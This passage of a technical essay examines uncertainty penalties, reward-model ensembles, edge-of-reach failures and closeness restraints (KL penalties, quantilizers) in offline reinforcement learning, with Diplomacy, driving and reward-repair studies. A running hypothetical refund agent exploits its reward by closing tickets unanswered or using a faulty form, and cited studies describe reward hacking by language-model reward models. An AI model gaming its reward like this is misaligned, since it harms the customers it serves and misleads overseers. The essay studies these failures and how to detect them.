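Yu and colleagues tested whether the agent could use its freedom by giving it tasks that did not appear in the logs. In one task, they took records of a simulated cheetah learning to run and changed the reward to favor jumping. In a second, they took records of a four-legged "ant" learning to run straight ahead and rewarded it for running at a 30-degree angle. The table compares MOPO with the better of two variants of Wu and colleagues' closeness penalty.

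| Task | Best logged episode | Closeness penalty | Simulator without penalty | Simulator with uncertainty penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, jumping | 1,809 | 1,070 | 2,971 | 4,017 |
| Ant, running at an angle | 2,312 | 2,333 | 14 | 2,531 |

On the jumping task, training in the simulator without the uncertainty penalty was enough to outperform the logged behavior, and adding the penalty made the results better and much more consistent between runs. On the task of running at an angle, training without the penalty failed almost completely. The closeness penalty did nearly as well as the uncertainty penalty on that task, presumably because running at an angle isn't so different from running straight ahead.

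Staying close to the reference behavior did better than penalizing model uncertainty when the logs were narrow. With records from a single partly trained policy on the Walker2d robot, Wu and colleagues' method scored 81.3 on a scale where an expert gets 100, and MOPO scored 17.8. Yu and colleagues suspected that such uniform records were not enough to learn a good simulator. But much of the gap was evidently due to poor settings. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) later reached 79.7 on the same task by changing the penalty, its weight, the number of networks and the length of the simulated episodes.

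This freedom could be valuable for the refund agent. Suppose staff would use a new procedure once in a million tickets, and the simulator correctly gives it a reward of 1.10, with a disagreement of 0.05. With λ = 1, the procedure would score 1.05, more than any honest alternative, and the agent could use it on every ticket, while the quantilizer could use it on only one in 100,000.

### The refund agent under an uncertainty penalty

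Without that invented procedure, the agent has its original four strategies. Subtracting λ times the ensemble disagreement from each simulated reward gives these scores:

| Setting | A: usual | B: thorough | C: unanswered | D: faulty form | Choice | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.20 | D | 0 |
| λ = 1 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.60 | C | −9 |
| λ = 10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.80 | −4.80 | C | −9 |
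| λ = 1, disagreement on D only 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 1.15 | D | 0 |

At λ = 1, the penalty works as intended and rules out the form that the simulator wrongly accepts. The agent then closes every ticket unanswered. This is worse for the company than having no penalty, because D was preventing something more harmful. This ranking of harms comes from the invented numbers, but it could easily occur in practice, since simulator errors aren't necessarily more damaging than omissions in the reward.

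Raising λ increases C's lead over B, from 0.23 at λ = 1 to 0.50 at λ = 10, because the simulator's uncertainty is lower for C than for the honest procedures. A MOReL-style threshold has the same weakness, since any threshold that allows A and B also allows C. A threshold of 0.03 would classify both honest procedures as unknown and leave closing tickets as the only permitted strategy. Other actions that cut an interaction short may often be just as predictable.

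The rejection of D is also less secure than it looks. D's simulated reward is 1.20 too high, but the penalty at λ = 1 is only 0.60, so the theorem's condition doesn't hold. The agent still rejects D because the penalty puts its score below C's, which happens whenever the disagreement on D is above 0.22. An estimate can be much too small and still lead the agent to reject a bad strategy, if it is large enough relative to the estimates for the other strategies.

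In the last row of the table, the ensemble's members agree on a wrong prediction about D because they have all learned the same mistake. Better uncertainty estimates can help with this error, but not with C, where the ensemble's confident prediction is correct and the harm lies in something the reward omits.

### How well disagreement tracks error

Lu and colleagues measured how closely several penalties tracked the simulator's actual errors. In the easier test, they trained simulators on one set of logs and checked them on logs from other policies. In the harder test, they trained agents without any penalty and selected those whose simulated reward exceeded their real reward by the most. They replayed these agents' simulated actions in the real environment to see where the predictions were wrong.

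The table shows rank correlations between penalty and error, where 1 would mean that the penalty put all errors in the right order.

| Penalty | HalfCheetah, other logs | HalfCheetah, exploiting agents | Hopper, other logs | Hopper, exploiting agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO's largest standard deviation | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| MOReL's largest pairwise difference | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
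| Overall ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

On HalfCheetah, all three became noticeably less reliable on agents that had learned to exploit the simulator, which are the agents a penalty is supposed to stop. A developer who tests a penalty only on held-out logs could therefore overestimate its reliability.

Lu and colleagues also found that the penalties were better at detecting prediction errors than at detecting distance from the logs. An ensemble can assign low uncertainty to behavior far from its data. They suggest this may be why these methods succeed, since accurate predictions of unfamiliar behavior allow an agent to improve. But it also means that an unforeseen strategy won't reliably trigger the penalty just because it is unfamiliar.

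It is often easier to rank a model's errors correctly than to estimate their size. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) tested the published simulator of a four-legged robot, whose developers penalize disagreement among five predictors. Over 100 simulated steps, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90. But only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with the roughly 68% expected if the disagreement had matched the errors in size.

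A larger λ could correct some of this. However, the spread was too small by a factor of 6.6 at a single step and 31 at 100 steps, so no constant λ could correct both. Singh traces part of this growth to the released code, which keeps the predictors from drifting apart by giving each one the ensemble's average prediction as its next input. When each predictor continued from its own output, coverage rose from 4.6% to 33%.

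Rescaling the spread separately for each length of simulation brought one-standard-deviation coverage close to its target. Two-standard-deviation coverage at 100 steps was still 84% instead of the expected 95%, because large errors were more common than expected. Such errors matter most for an agent in training, which moves toward the predictions most favorable to it. Singh studied one robot on flat ground and did not train a policy, so the effect of the bad scaling on a trained policy is unknown.

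The robot's predictors also output estimates of their own standard deviations, the kind of quantity MOPO uses for its penalty. The training loss was lowest when these estimates were zero, so they had shrunk to about 1/1,800 of the actual error. The released method ignores them, but a developer who used them as MOPO does would have had almost no penalty.

For large video simulators, one alternative is to train a separate model to recognize bad predictions. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, did this for a robot manipulation simulator built on a 5-billion-parameter video model. They had the simulator predict the results of recorded actions, compared the generated video with what really happened, and trained a detector to estimate the discrepancy. During policy training, they reduced the reward for each stretch of video in proportion to the estimated discrepancy.

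On 50 video clips that people had labeled, the detector ranked a faulty clip above a sound one about 94% of the time. A standard measure of image quality did so only 31% of the time, which is worse than guessing, so a convincing image did not indicate a correct prediction. Training with the detector raised average success on three groups of simulated tasks from 60.9% to 63.7%. Success rose by 8 points on spatial tasks but fell by 2.4 points on goal-based tasks, where a stronger penalty worked better. On a physical robot, the method succeeded in 32 of 40 trials with the detector and 29 without it.

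The detector was trained on recorded actions because only those have a known outcome, so its accuracy on actions an agent discovers during training is harder to check. A separate model scores success from the generated images. If the images are accurate but that model rewards the wrong thing, the detector barely changes the reward.

A developer whose simulator is a language model might prompt it to state its uncertainty. *OpenEstimate* (2025) tested how well language models express uncertainty about real-world quantities. The relationship between stated uncertainty and accuracy depended strongly on the subject. On questions from Pitchbook, a database of company finances, the models were more confident and less accurate than a simple estimate from five samples. A single λ would therefore penalize errors in some domains much more than in others.

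### Errors that every member shares

An ensemble can reveal only the errors on which its members differ. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, make this exact for models that predict text. The error in question is the avoidable part, beyond the randomness of the text itself:

average error of the members = disagreement + error of the combined ensemble

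Combining the predictions of an ensemble's members removes the part of the error that comes from their disagreement. No penalty based on disagreement can measure the error that remains. If all members make the same mistake, disagreement is zero and the penalty measures none of the error.

Larger models improve the balance by making disagreement a larger share of the total error. Fitted trends for one family of models suggest that a tenfold increase in size would reduce disagreement by about 31% and the error it doesn't reveal by about 42%. This estimate depends on how much of the error is unavoidable, which is uncertain, and it concerns ordinary text rather than simulated environments.

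Developers seldom train several large language models from scratch, though, because continuing one partly trained model in several ways is much cheaper. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that models that separate halfway through training lose about 63% of the disagreement that independent models would have. If they separate with a tenth of training left, the projected loss is 82%. Adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a shared model, reduced disagreement by a further factor of two to four compared with continuing to train the full model. An ensemble of simulators fine-tuned from one base model would probably have the same problem.

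Training the ensemble members to disagree doesn't solve the problem. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues rewarded diversity during training, disagreement rose mainly because the individual models got worse.

Ensembles of reward models have the same weakness. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, then scores new answers by how much people would like them. If training optimizes this score too strongly, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call overoptimization.

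Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, replaced human judges with a 7-billion-parameter model and treated its scores as the truth. They trained ensembles of five smaller reward models on its choices, sometimes reversing a quarter of them to imitate human disagreement. Taking the lowest of the five scores, or subtracting a multiple of their variance from their average, prevented overoptimization in best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 candidates.

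With reinforcement learning, these reward model ensembles reduced overoptimization but didn't stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of performance. Stopping it with a single reward model required a coefficient of 0.2, which made the results considerably worse.

In Coste and colleagues' experiment, using an ensemble makes it safe to weaken the KL penalty twentyfold because the large model's scores define the true reward, and the only danger is failing to learn them. If the reward omits some harm, a weaker KL penalty also gives the agent more room for strategies like closing tickets unanswered, and the uncertainty penalty won't discourage them when the ensemble's members agree on the reward.

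*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used real human preferences and came to a less favorable conclusion. The researchers pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of training text. They made five reward models from each, for a total of 25 per task and model size. These reward models were about equally accurate on familiar data, but their scores differed much more on answers selected for a high score, especially if they came from different pretrained models.

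Reward models from the same pretrained model tended to overrate the same answers, so ensembles of them gave less protection than ensembles from different pretrained models. Both kinds beat a single reward model, but neither eliminated reward hacking. Training for factual accuracy produced summaries that were too short, training for summary quality produced ones that were too long, and assistants trained to be helpful overused formulaic answers. In one case, all the reward models in an ensemble gave a good score to a long reply that didn't address the request.

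Eisenstein and colleagues trained every reward model for a task on the same preference data. If the annotators tended to prefer long answers, each model could learn to reward length, whatever its seed. Adding models to the ensemble would then give a more precise estimate of the same bias.

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one reward model three small output layers and found that it performed about as well as three separate models. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes other designs that use adapters, average the weights of several models or route each answer to specialized parts of one network. Most of these designs share a base model, however, and Eisenstein and colleagues found many of the shared errors in ensembles that do. The three-layer design may have matched the separate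 models partly because those models were already similar.

### What better estimates would change

Defenders of uncertainty penalties can fairly say that many of these problems are technical. Developers can train ensemble members separately, let each continue from its own predictions, correct the scale for longer simulations and add a detector for visible errors. Each of these steps would make it harder for an agent to benefit from a strategy like D. As simulators grow, more of their error may also show up as disagreement between ensemble members.

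But even a perfect estimate would lower only D's score, to its real value of zero. The agent would still close tickets without answering them, as it would in a perfect simulator.

Simulators are usually uncertain about rare behavior, so an uncertainty penalty also discourages unforeseen strategies as a side effect. If the company has logs of 100,000 tickets, only about 90 of them show Strategy C, and so few examples of a more complicated strategy might well leave the ensemble's uncertainty high. This protection weakens as more data or better generalization reduces the simulator's uncertainty, because the strategy remains just as harmful while the penalty on it shrinks. With exact dynamics, the penalty disappears.

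Some methods use closeness only to improve the uncertainty estimates. In *Spurious Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Fu and colleagues (2021) define a valid estimate as one that, with high probability, is at least as large as the error for every state and action. They found that ensembles alone were not good enough, so early in training they also keep the agent close to the logged actions, which gives the ensemble time to learn the familiar region well. They then reduce the weight on closeness toward zero to avoid a bias toward the old behavior. This makes sense for prediction errors, but by the end of training almost nothing would keep the refund agent from a rare strategy that the model predicts well.

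The penalty could in principle also cover uncertainty about the reward. This would not help with the refund agent if its reward is a fixed formula that counts closed tickets, because every member of the ensemble would calculate the same number. If the company replaced the formula with reward models trained on human judgments, C would lose points only if some of those models had learned that leaving a customer unanswered is bad. They could not have learned this from judges who saw only that a ticket had closed.

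## Testing whether model error is the whole problem

The refund agent would close tickets unanswered even with perfect estimates of the simulator's error. The developer of a real agent has no table of true values to reveal this, but can look for such problems by retraining the agent without the simulator's errors.

### A diagnostic procedure

The test needs an exact simulator, meaning a program that follows the real environment's own rules. For the refund agent, this could be a test copy of the company's ticket and payment software. The procedure is:

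1. Train one agent in the learned simulator without any restraint, one with a closeness limit and one with an uncertainty penalty.
2. Train agents in the exact simulator with the same reward, algorithm and settings. An uncertainty penalty is zero there, so this takes only two runs, one without restraint and one with the closeness limit.
3. Run every trained agent in the exact simulator and record its reward.
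4. Have people judge what each agent did without looking at its reward, for example by asking a sample of customers whether they got their money.

Step 4 is necessary because the exact simulator also gives Strategy C a reward of 1.00. The difference between a strategy's rewards in the two simulators is prediction error, and any hidden cost beyond that comes from what the reward omits. Strategy D earns 1.20 in the learned simulator and 0 in the exact one, so its hidden cost is entirely due to prediction error. Strategy C earns the same reward in both, so its hidden cost of 10 is entirely due to what the reward omits.

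| Restraint | Choice, learned simulator | True value | Choice, exact simulator | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | D | 0 | C | −9 |
| Uncertainty penalty, λ = 1 | C | −9 | C | −9 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | B on 99% of tickets | 0.711 | B on 99% of tickets | 0.712 |

If a harm appears only in the learned simulator, model error caused it, and better predictions or an uncertainty penalty are suitable fixes. The refund agent would fit this case if D were its only bad option, because the unrestrained agent would then choose the thorough procedure, B, in the exact simulator.

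If a harm persists under exact dynamics, it has a cause other than model error, and the agent's reward helps to identify that cause. If the reward is high but the outcome is bad, the reward omits something, as with C. A low reward suggests that the training algorithm failed to optimize it.

Harm can also appear in the exact simulator alone, as the first row of the table shows. Without a restraint, the agent in the learned simulator never settles on C, because D scores higher. Correcting the simulator removes D, so the agent settles on C and behaves worse.

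If the uncertainty penalty prevents a harm in the learned simulator but the harm returns under exact dynamics, the penalty worked only because the simulator's predictions about that strategy were uncertain. If the harm occurs under exact dynamics despite the closeness limit, either the limit is too loose or the reference policy already includes the harmful behavior. Finding no harm in any of the five runs is weak evidence of safety, because longer training might still find a harmful strategy.

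An exact simulator may be too slow or expensive for training. A developer can instead replay the trained agent's actions in the real system or a test copy, as Lu and colleagues did to find where their simulators were wrong. But a replay tests only the strategy the agent found. Replaying D would show that the payment system rejects the form, and the developer would reasonably blame the simulator. The developer would discover C only after correcting the simulator and retraining the agent.

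### Uncertainty penalties under exact dynamics

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ran part of this test on methods such as MOPO and MOReL. They replaced the learned dynamics with the true dynamics and changed nothing else. These methods are the same procedure without their penalties, so one set of runs covers them all.

The table shows scores on D4RL, a standard collection of logs from simulated robots. An expert scores 100. "Medium" logs come from a partly trained policy, "mixed" logs from that policy's training, and "medium-expert" logs from both that policy and an expert. MOBILE was the leading method among those that penalize uncertainty, and RAVL is the remedy that Sims and colleagues propose.

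| Robot and logs | MOBILE, learned dynamics | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
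| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

With perfect predictions, MOBILE's score fell by more than 80% on five of the nine datasets and held steady on only two. If prediction error had been the only problem, its scores should have risen.

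The cause lies in how these methods learn values. Write Q(s, a) for the agent's value estimate for action a in state s, and s′ for the state that follows. Each update uses the estimate for the next state to correct the one before it:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ · Q(s′, π(s′))

As in MOPO, each simulated episode, or rollout, usually starts from a logged state and stops after a few steps, k, to limit prediction errors. Some states can be reached in k steps but never in fewer, whatever the agent does. Sims and colleagues call these edge-of-reach states. They appear in the update only as the next state, s′, at the end of a rollout. The agent relies on their values but never acts from them, so no experience corrects those values.

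Offline reinforcement learning without a simulator favors overrated actions that are missing from the logs. A simulator lets the agent try those actions, but if rollouts are short, a similar problem occurs at the states where they end, because training favors actions that lead to the most overrated of those states.

Sims and colleagues confirmed this in a toy task where an agent moves around a plane with exact dynamics. A full episode lasts 30 steps, but they trained the agent on 10-step rollouts. Performance improved for about 25 rounds of training and then deteriorated. By the end, the agent ignored the reward and headed for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state. Supplying correct values for only the edge-of-reach states fixed the problem, although this changed the values of just 0.4% of states during training.

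They also checked whether false rewards from the learned simulator could explain the exploding value estimates on the robot tasks. That would have required simulated rewards of around 100 million, but they stayed below 10 and were no larger than the true rewards. Uncertainty penalties apparently helped for a different reason than their designers thought. Simulator predictions tend to be less certain far from the logs, where most edge-of-reach states are, so the penalties discouraged the agent from going to those states.

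RAVL, short for Reach-Aware Value Learning, drops the uncertainty penalty and trains several value estimates, using the lowest of them in each update:

Qₙ(s, a) ← r + γ · minᵢ Qᵢ(s′, π(s′))

RAVL's value estimates differ most at states whose values training never corrects, so using the lowest estimate removes most of the overestimation there. This doesn't depend on errors in the simulator, and RAVL still works when the dynamics are exact.

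Longer rollouts are another possible remedy. They reduce the bias that short rollouts build up in the value estimates, but they build up prediction errors, as *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) explains. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) removed the uncertainty penalty and let rollouts continue until ensemble disagreement exceeded the highest level in the logs, often for 64 to 512 steps. The value estimate at the end of such a long rollout matters much less. With γ = 0.99, it keeps 90% of its weight after 10 steps but less than 1% after 500.

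On 12 D4RL datasets, this method averaged 80.1, compared with 83.6 for the best competing method. Its average fell to 22.5 when rollouts were stopped at the 90th percentile of disagreement, and to 57.4 when rollouts stayed long but a heavy uncertainty penalty was added. Long rollouts don't solve the problem everywhere, since on six maze tasks the method averaged only 28.8, against 64.9 for the best competing method with a simulator.

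These experiments show that exact dynamics can make an agent fail, but they contain no unforeseen strategies. An unforeseen strategy earns high reward, and the failing robots earned very little. RAVL also fixes the failure without a reference policy. It would not help the refund agent, which makes a single choice per ticket and so has no later states to misjudge. Trained using RAVL with exact dynamics, the refund agent would still choose C.

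Given these results, a developer should use complete episodes in at least one of the exact-simulator runs, because with short rollouts a failure of value learning could look like a fault in the reward. Training methods that score whole episodes and learn no value estimates avoid edge-of-reach states.

### Human-like play in Diplomacy

Researchers also keep agents close to human behavior in games whose rules are known exactly, because the agents have to work with people. In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself and can settle on habits that work well with those copies but confuse anyone else.

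Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. A unit can support another player's move, and players need allies to do well. In the "no-press" version, however, they can't talk and must show their intentions through their moves.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) introduced a search method called piKL in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. The method first trains a reference policy to imitate human games. On each turn, it looks for orders with a high value of expected score minus λ times the KL divergence from the reference policy. The researchers tested how closely piKL matched human moves in 226 recorded games and how well it played in 700 games against six copies of the reference policy.

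With λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human moves about as well as the reference policy and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, it beat search without a penalty by about 5% in score and 6% in predicting human moves. Even the search without a penalty considered at most 30 actions per player, drawn from those the human-trained policy rated most likely. This shortlist may have prevented more of the strange moves than the penalty did.

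In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended piKL to self-play training and called the resulting agents Diplodocus. They held a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants. Each game had one agent and six people, who didn't know which player was the agent. An even split of the points would give each player 14.3%.

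| Agent | Training | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play close to human play | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a looser limit | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | No limit on itself, but played against imitations of people | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% | 32 |

Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which. Each chose a Diplodocus agent as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

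DORA's poor result shows how badly self-play can transfer to games with people, even with perfect knowledge of the rules. But BRBot complicates the case for closeness, because it did nearly as well as Diplodocus by training against human-like players, with nothing keeping its own play close to theirs. The standard errors were about 4 percentage points, so the tournament doesn't clearly show which of the two is better. In a separate test against other programs, Diplodocus scored much higher, at 28% to 29% compared with BRBot's 18%.

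Diplodocus also stays less close to human play than its description suggests. It uses values of λ up to 0.1 to predict other players' moves, but 0.0001 to choose its own moves after the first turn. At that weight, always choosing an action that people choose one time in a million would incur a penalty of about 0.0014 points, in a game worth 1 point in total. Staying close to human play therefore mostly helps the agent predict other players and hardly restricts its own moves.

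Human data and reward can also complement each other in fully cooperative games. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) trained agents to stand in for human players of Hanabi, a card game in which all players share one score. Agents that only imitated people scored zero in 70.92% of three-player games among themselves. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from the imitation policy reduced this to 0.27%.

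### Driving among people

In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) used a coded simulator that reconstructs recorded traffic scenes. The agent earned one point for reaching its destination and nothing otherwise, and the simulator removed any car that crashed or left the road. The reference policy imitated just 30 minutes of human driving. Their method, HR-PPO, adds a KL penalty to the standard reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, but measures the divergence in the opposite direction from piKL.

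In each of 10,000 new test scenes, an agent drove one car while all other vehicles repeated their recorded movements. Some agents had trained against copies of themselves, and others against recorded human drivers.

| Agent | Trained against | Reached goal | Left the road | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | None | 44.0% | 19.1% | 14.4% |
| PPO | Copies of itself | 67.4% | 7.0% | 27.3% |
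| HR-PPO | Copies of itself | 76.3% | 9.3% | 14.7% |
| PPO | Recorded drivers | 71.7% | 10.3% | 19.5% |
| HR-PPO | Recorded drivers | 72.7% | 11.9% | 11.4% |

Staying close to human driving nearly halved collisions for agents trained in self-play. On the training scenes, it also reduced the average distance from the human drivers' paths from 1.32 to 0.54. It slightly increased the share of cars that left the road, probably because the reference policy also often drove off the road.

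The simulator moves the cars correctly, but in self-play the other drivers don't behave like people, which is a kind of model error. Replacing them with recorded drivers eliminated some of the collisions, and keeping the agent close to the reference behavior still helped after that change. The recorded drivers are also imperfect, because they can't brake or swerve when the agent does something unexpected.

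Two follow-ups changed the reference policy and the scale of training. *SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) replaced the small imitation policy with a large traffic model that observes every vehicle. The resulting agent scored 0.741 on a standard measure of realism, compared with 0.716 for HR-PPO and 0.710 for PPO. With a much weaker reference model, which itself scored 0.636, the agent still scored 0.732.

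Chang and colleagues warn that this measure rewards similarity to the logs even when the logs are a poor guide. When a recorded car turned into a parking lot, their agent lost points for safely continuing straight. Where sensor noise made recorded cars appear to collide, agents could gain points by reproducing those apparent collisions.

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained agents for 20 billion simulated steps, compared with 140 million in the earlier study. The reward was +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. The agent trained with a KL penalty toward a reference policy, which had learned from 30 minutes of driving, caused a collision in 0.7% of test scenes, compared with 2.1% without the penalty. An imitation model trained on 52 days of driving caused a collision in 1.6%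 of scenes. As in the earlier study, agents trained with the penalty left the road more often, in 1.4% of scenes compared with 0.6% without it.

Collisions also became less severe with the penalty. The share of agent-caused collisions that exceeded 15 miles per hour, measured by the change in speed at impact, fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. Over 10,000 scenes, that amounts to dozens of severe collisions for the unrestrained agent and about one for the restrained agent. The restrained agent kept a greater distance from other cars and took an average of 64 steps to finish a trip, compared with 38 for the unrestrained agent.

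Training directly against recorded drivers reduced at-fault collisions further, to between 0.2% and 0.3%. Those agents did worse in traffic with copies of themselves, so they may have learned to deal with the recordings more than with drivers in general. Still, the lower collision rate suggests that much of the original problem was an unrealistic picture of other drivers.

### Conventions and catastrophes

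Most of this work shows that staying close to reference behavior helps agents follow human conventions, which is different from preventing catastrophe. Driving on the left is safe in Britain and dangerous in France because its safety depends on what other drivers expect, whereas closing a support ticket without answering it harms the customer whatever anyone expects. An agent could be easy to cooperate with and still use a harmful strategy that seldom affects its partners.

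The two goals also require different amounts of restraint. At Diplodocus's weight of 0.0001, the KL penalty for using C on every ticket would be only 0.0007, while C earns the refund agent 0.20 more than B. A setting that improves cooperation with people may therefore give almost no protection against rare strategies.

Staying close to human driving reduced severe crashes, which is the strongest evidence here that closeness can limit a harm the reward omits. The reward deducted the same amount for a gentle bump as for a high-speed crash, and it had no term for speed or following distance. But dangerous speed is a familiar risk that designers could easily have included, and 10,000 scenes provide very little evidence about a maneuver that people make once in a million trips. Cornelisse and Vinitsky wrote that it was unclear whether the KL penalty could make up for missing parts of the reward.

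Environments with a deliberately flawed reward test more directly whether model error is the whole problem. Carey's three games had exact dynamics, so they had no model error, but staying near human play still prevented the worst exploitation of the reward. Later experiments tested the same question in coded simulators of traffic, blood glucose and pandemics.

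## Choosing the reference behavior

Quantilizers and KL penalties both take the reference policy as given. If the reference behavior includes some harm, a 0.1-quantilizer can make that harm ten times as common. The company in the refund example therefore has to know how its staff really handle tickets, and how they would handle tickets unlike any they have seen.

### What a good reference requires

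The quantilizer's guarantee depends on the reference policy's average hidden cost, which combines how often a harm occurs with how bad it is. Suppose the staff also had a one-in-a-million chance of leaking the customer database on each ticket, with a hidden cost of one million. This would add 1 to their average hidden cost, about 110 times as much as Strategies C and D add together.

Reading old tickets would almost certainly not reveal this. An auditor who finds no case of some harm in 1,000 tickets can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about 0.3%, and a 0.1-quantilizer could raise a 0.3% rate to 3%. The audit is worth more if something else, such as a maximum refund or a lack of database access, limits the damage from a single action.

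The reference also has to cover the situations the agent will meet. Years of ordinary refunds show little about what the staff would do if the payment provider went bankrupt. An agent can also create new situations, for example by using the thorough procedure so often that managers stop reading what they sign.

Finally, the records should contain few mistakes and little misuse. If a dishonest employee sends one refund in 5,000 to a friend's account and those tickets score well, a 0.1-quantilizer may do the same on one ticket in 500. The company can delete the frauds it knows about before using the records, but harms that nobody has recognized will remain, and staying close to the reference behavior was meant to protect against those.

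### People, logs, imitators and earlier agents

A live demonstrator sees the same ticket as the agent, which largely solves the coverage problem. Staying close to what such people do is safe if they rarely cause harm and have the time and information to judge the case. However, a person answers with a single action, and the restraint requires a probability. The company would have to ask about the same ticket many thousands of times to distinguish an action that people take once in a thousand times from one they take once in a million. Live demonstrators are therefore more useful for checking an unusual action than for supplying the reference probabilities.

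Logs show how often staff actually take each action, including shortcuts they might not take while someone is watching. But no two tickets are identical, so the company has to group them before counting, and a group that is too broad can make a harmful action look normal. Suppose customers withdraw 20% of refund requests, and staff rightly close those tickets without an answer. If the company counts all refund tickets together, it will estimate a 20% chance that staff close any given one unanswered. A 0.1-quantilizer could then close every refund ticket unanswered.

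A model trained to imitate people doesn't need grouping, because it gives a probability for every action in every situation. Staying close to the model means safety only if these probabilities are about right, even for actions that people never take and in situations that the logs don't cover. This condition is hard to check, and the main objection to relying on closeness is that a good imitator will fail to meet it.

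The reference can also be an earlier version of the agent, which lets the agent improve beyond what people do, but small departures then multiply. Suppose the company trains a 0.1-quantilizer on the staff's behavior, then uses each agent as the reference for the next. No agent is more than ten times as likely as its reference to take any given action, but the third agent is a 0.001-quantilizer of the original staff's behavior, and it closes nine tickets in ten unanswered.

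An earlier version is therefore a safe reference only if someone checks it for harm before each new round. This check is more informative than auditing the staff because training has made the harm more common. In 1,000 tickets from the first agent, an auditor would expect to see nine cases of Strategy C, and the chance of seeing none would be only about 1 in 8,000. The auditor would still have to find out what happened to the customers.

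A comment on *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a post about using language models as references, proposes adding the model's outputs to its training data so that what counts as ordinary performance gradually rises. The commenter doesn't know whether this would be safer than asking for exceptional performance directly. The post's author finds it plausible that a continuous path leads from an average human to a very dangerous model.

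### When the reference is weak

A harmless reference policy can still perform the task badly. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) studied this problem in four simulated tasks, each with a flawed proxy reward.

| Task | Reference policy | Result of optimizing the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Setting pandemic rules | Imitation of real pandemic policies | Strict lockdowns even when infections are low |
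| Giving insulin to a diabetic patient | Imitation of a few expert demonstrations | Lower costs at the expense of the patient's health |
| Controlling self-driving cars on a highway | Imitation of a few human driving demonstrations | Cars block the on-ramp so that others can't merge |
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | A policy trained to water only some of them | The agent stays at a sprinkler that makes all the tomatoes look watered |

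Researchers who developed a method for repairing proxy rewards also tested training the agent on the proxy with a penalty for departing from the reference behavior. They used the true reward to choose the type of divergence and the penalty's weight, which a real developer couldn't do. The penalty still did worse than repairing the reward. They conclude that the references weren't good enough for any of the penalties they tested to work well.

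The repair method first trains an agent on the flawed reward. Judges then compare episodes from this agent with episodes from the reference policy, and the method learns a correction to the reward from their preferences. Where the flawed reward ranked a pair wrongly, the method favors lowering the worse episode's reward over raising the better one's. It then trains a new agent and repeats. Each round used 361 comparisons in the traffic and tomato tasks, 1,521 in the insulin task and 6,241 in the pandemic task. The resulting agents outperformed the reference policy in all four tasks.

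This method uses the reference only for comparison and does not keep the agent close to it. Even a randomly initialized reference policy worked about as well, whereas keeping an agent close to random behavior would make it useless. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried the closeness penalty in methods that learn from preferences, replacing the reference with the latest agent after each round. This did not substantially improve results.

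Repairing the reward requires judges who can recognize the harm. These experiments used simulated judges whose preferences came from the true reward, with some random noise. Real judges who saw only that a ticket had closed couldn't correct the refund agent's reward. The repair may also work only for strategies that training has already found. In the insulin task, training for much longer on the repaired reward eventually made the agent worse. A developer with a weak reference can use it to find and correct visible faults, but still needs a good reference to protect against faults that nobody can see.

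### Language models as references

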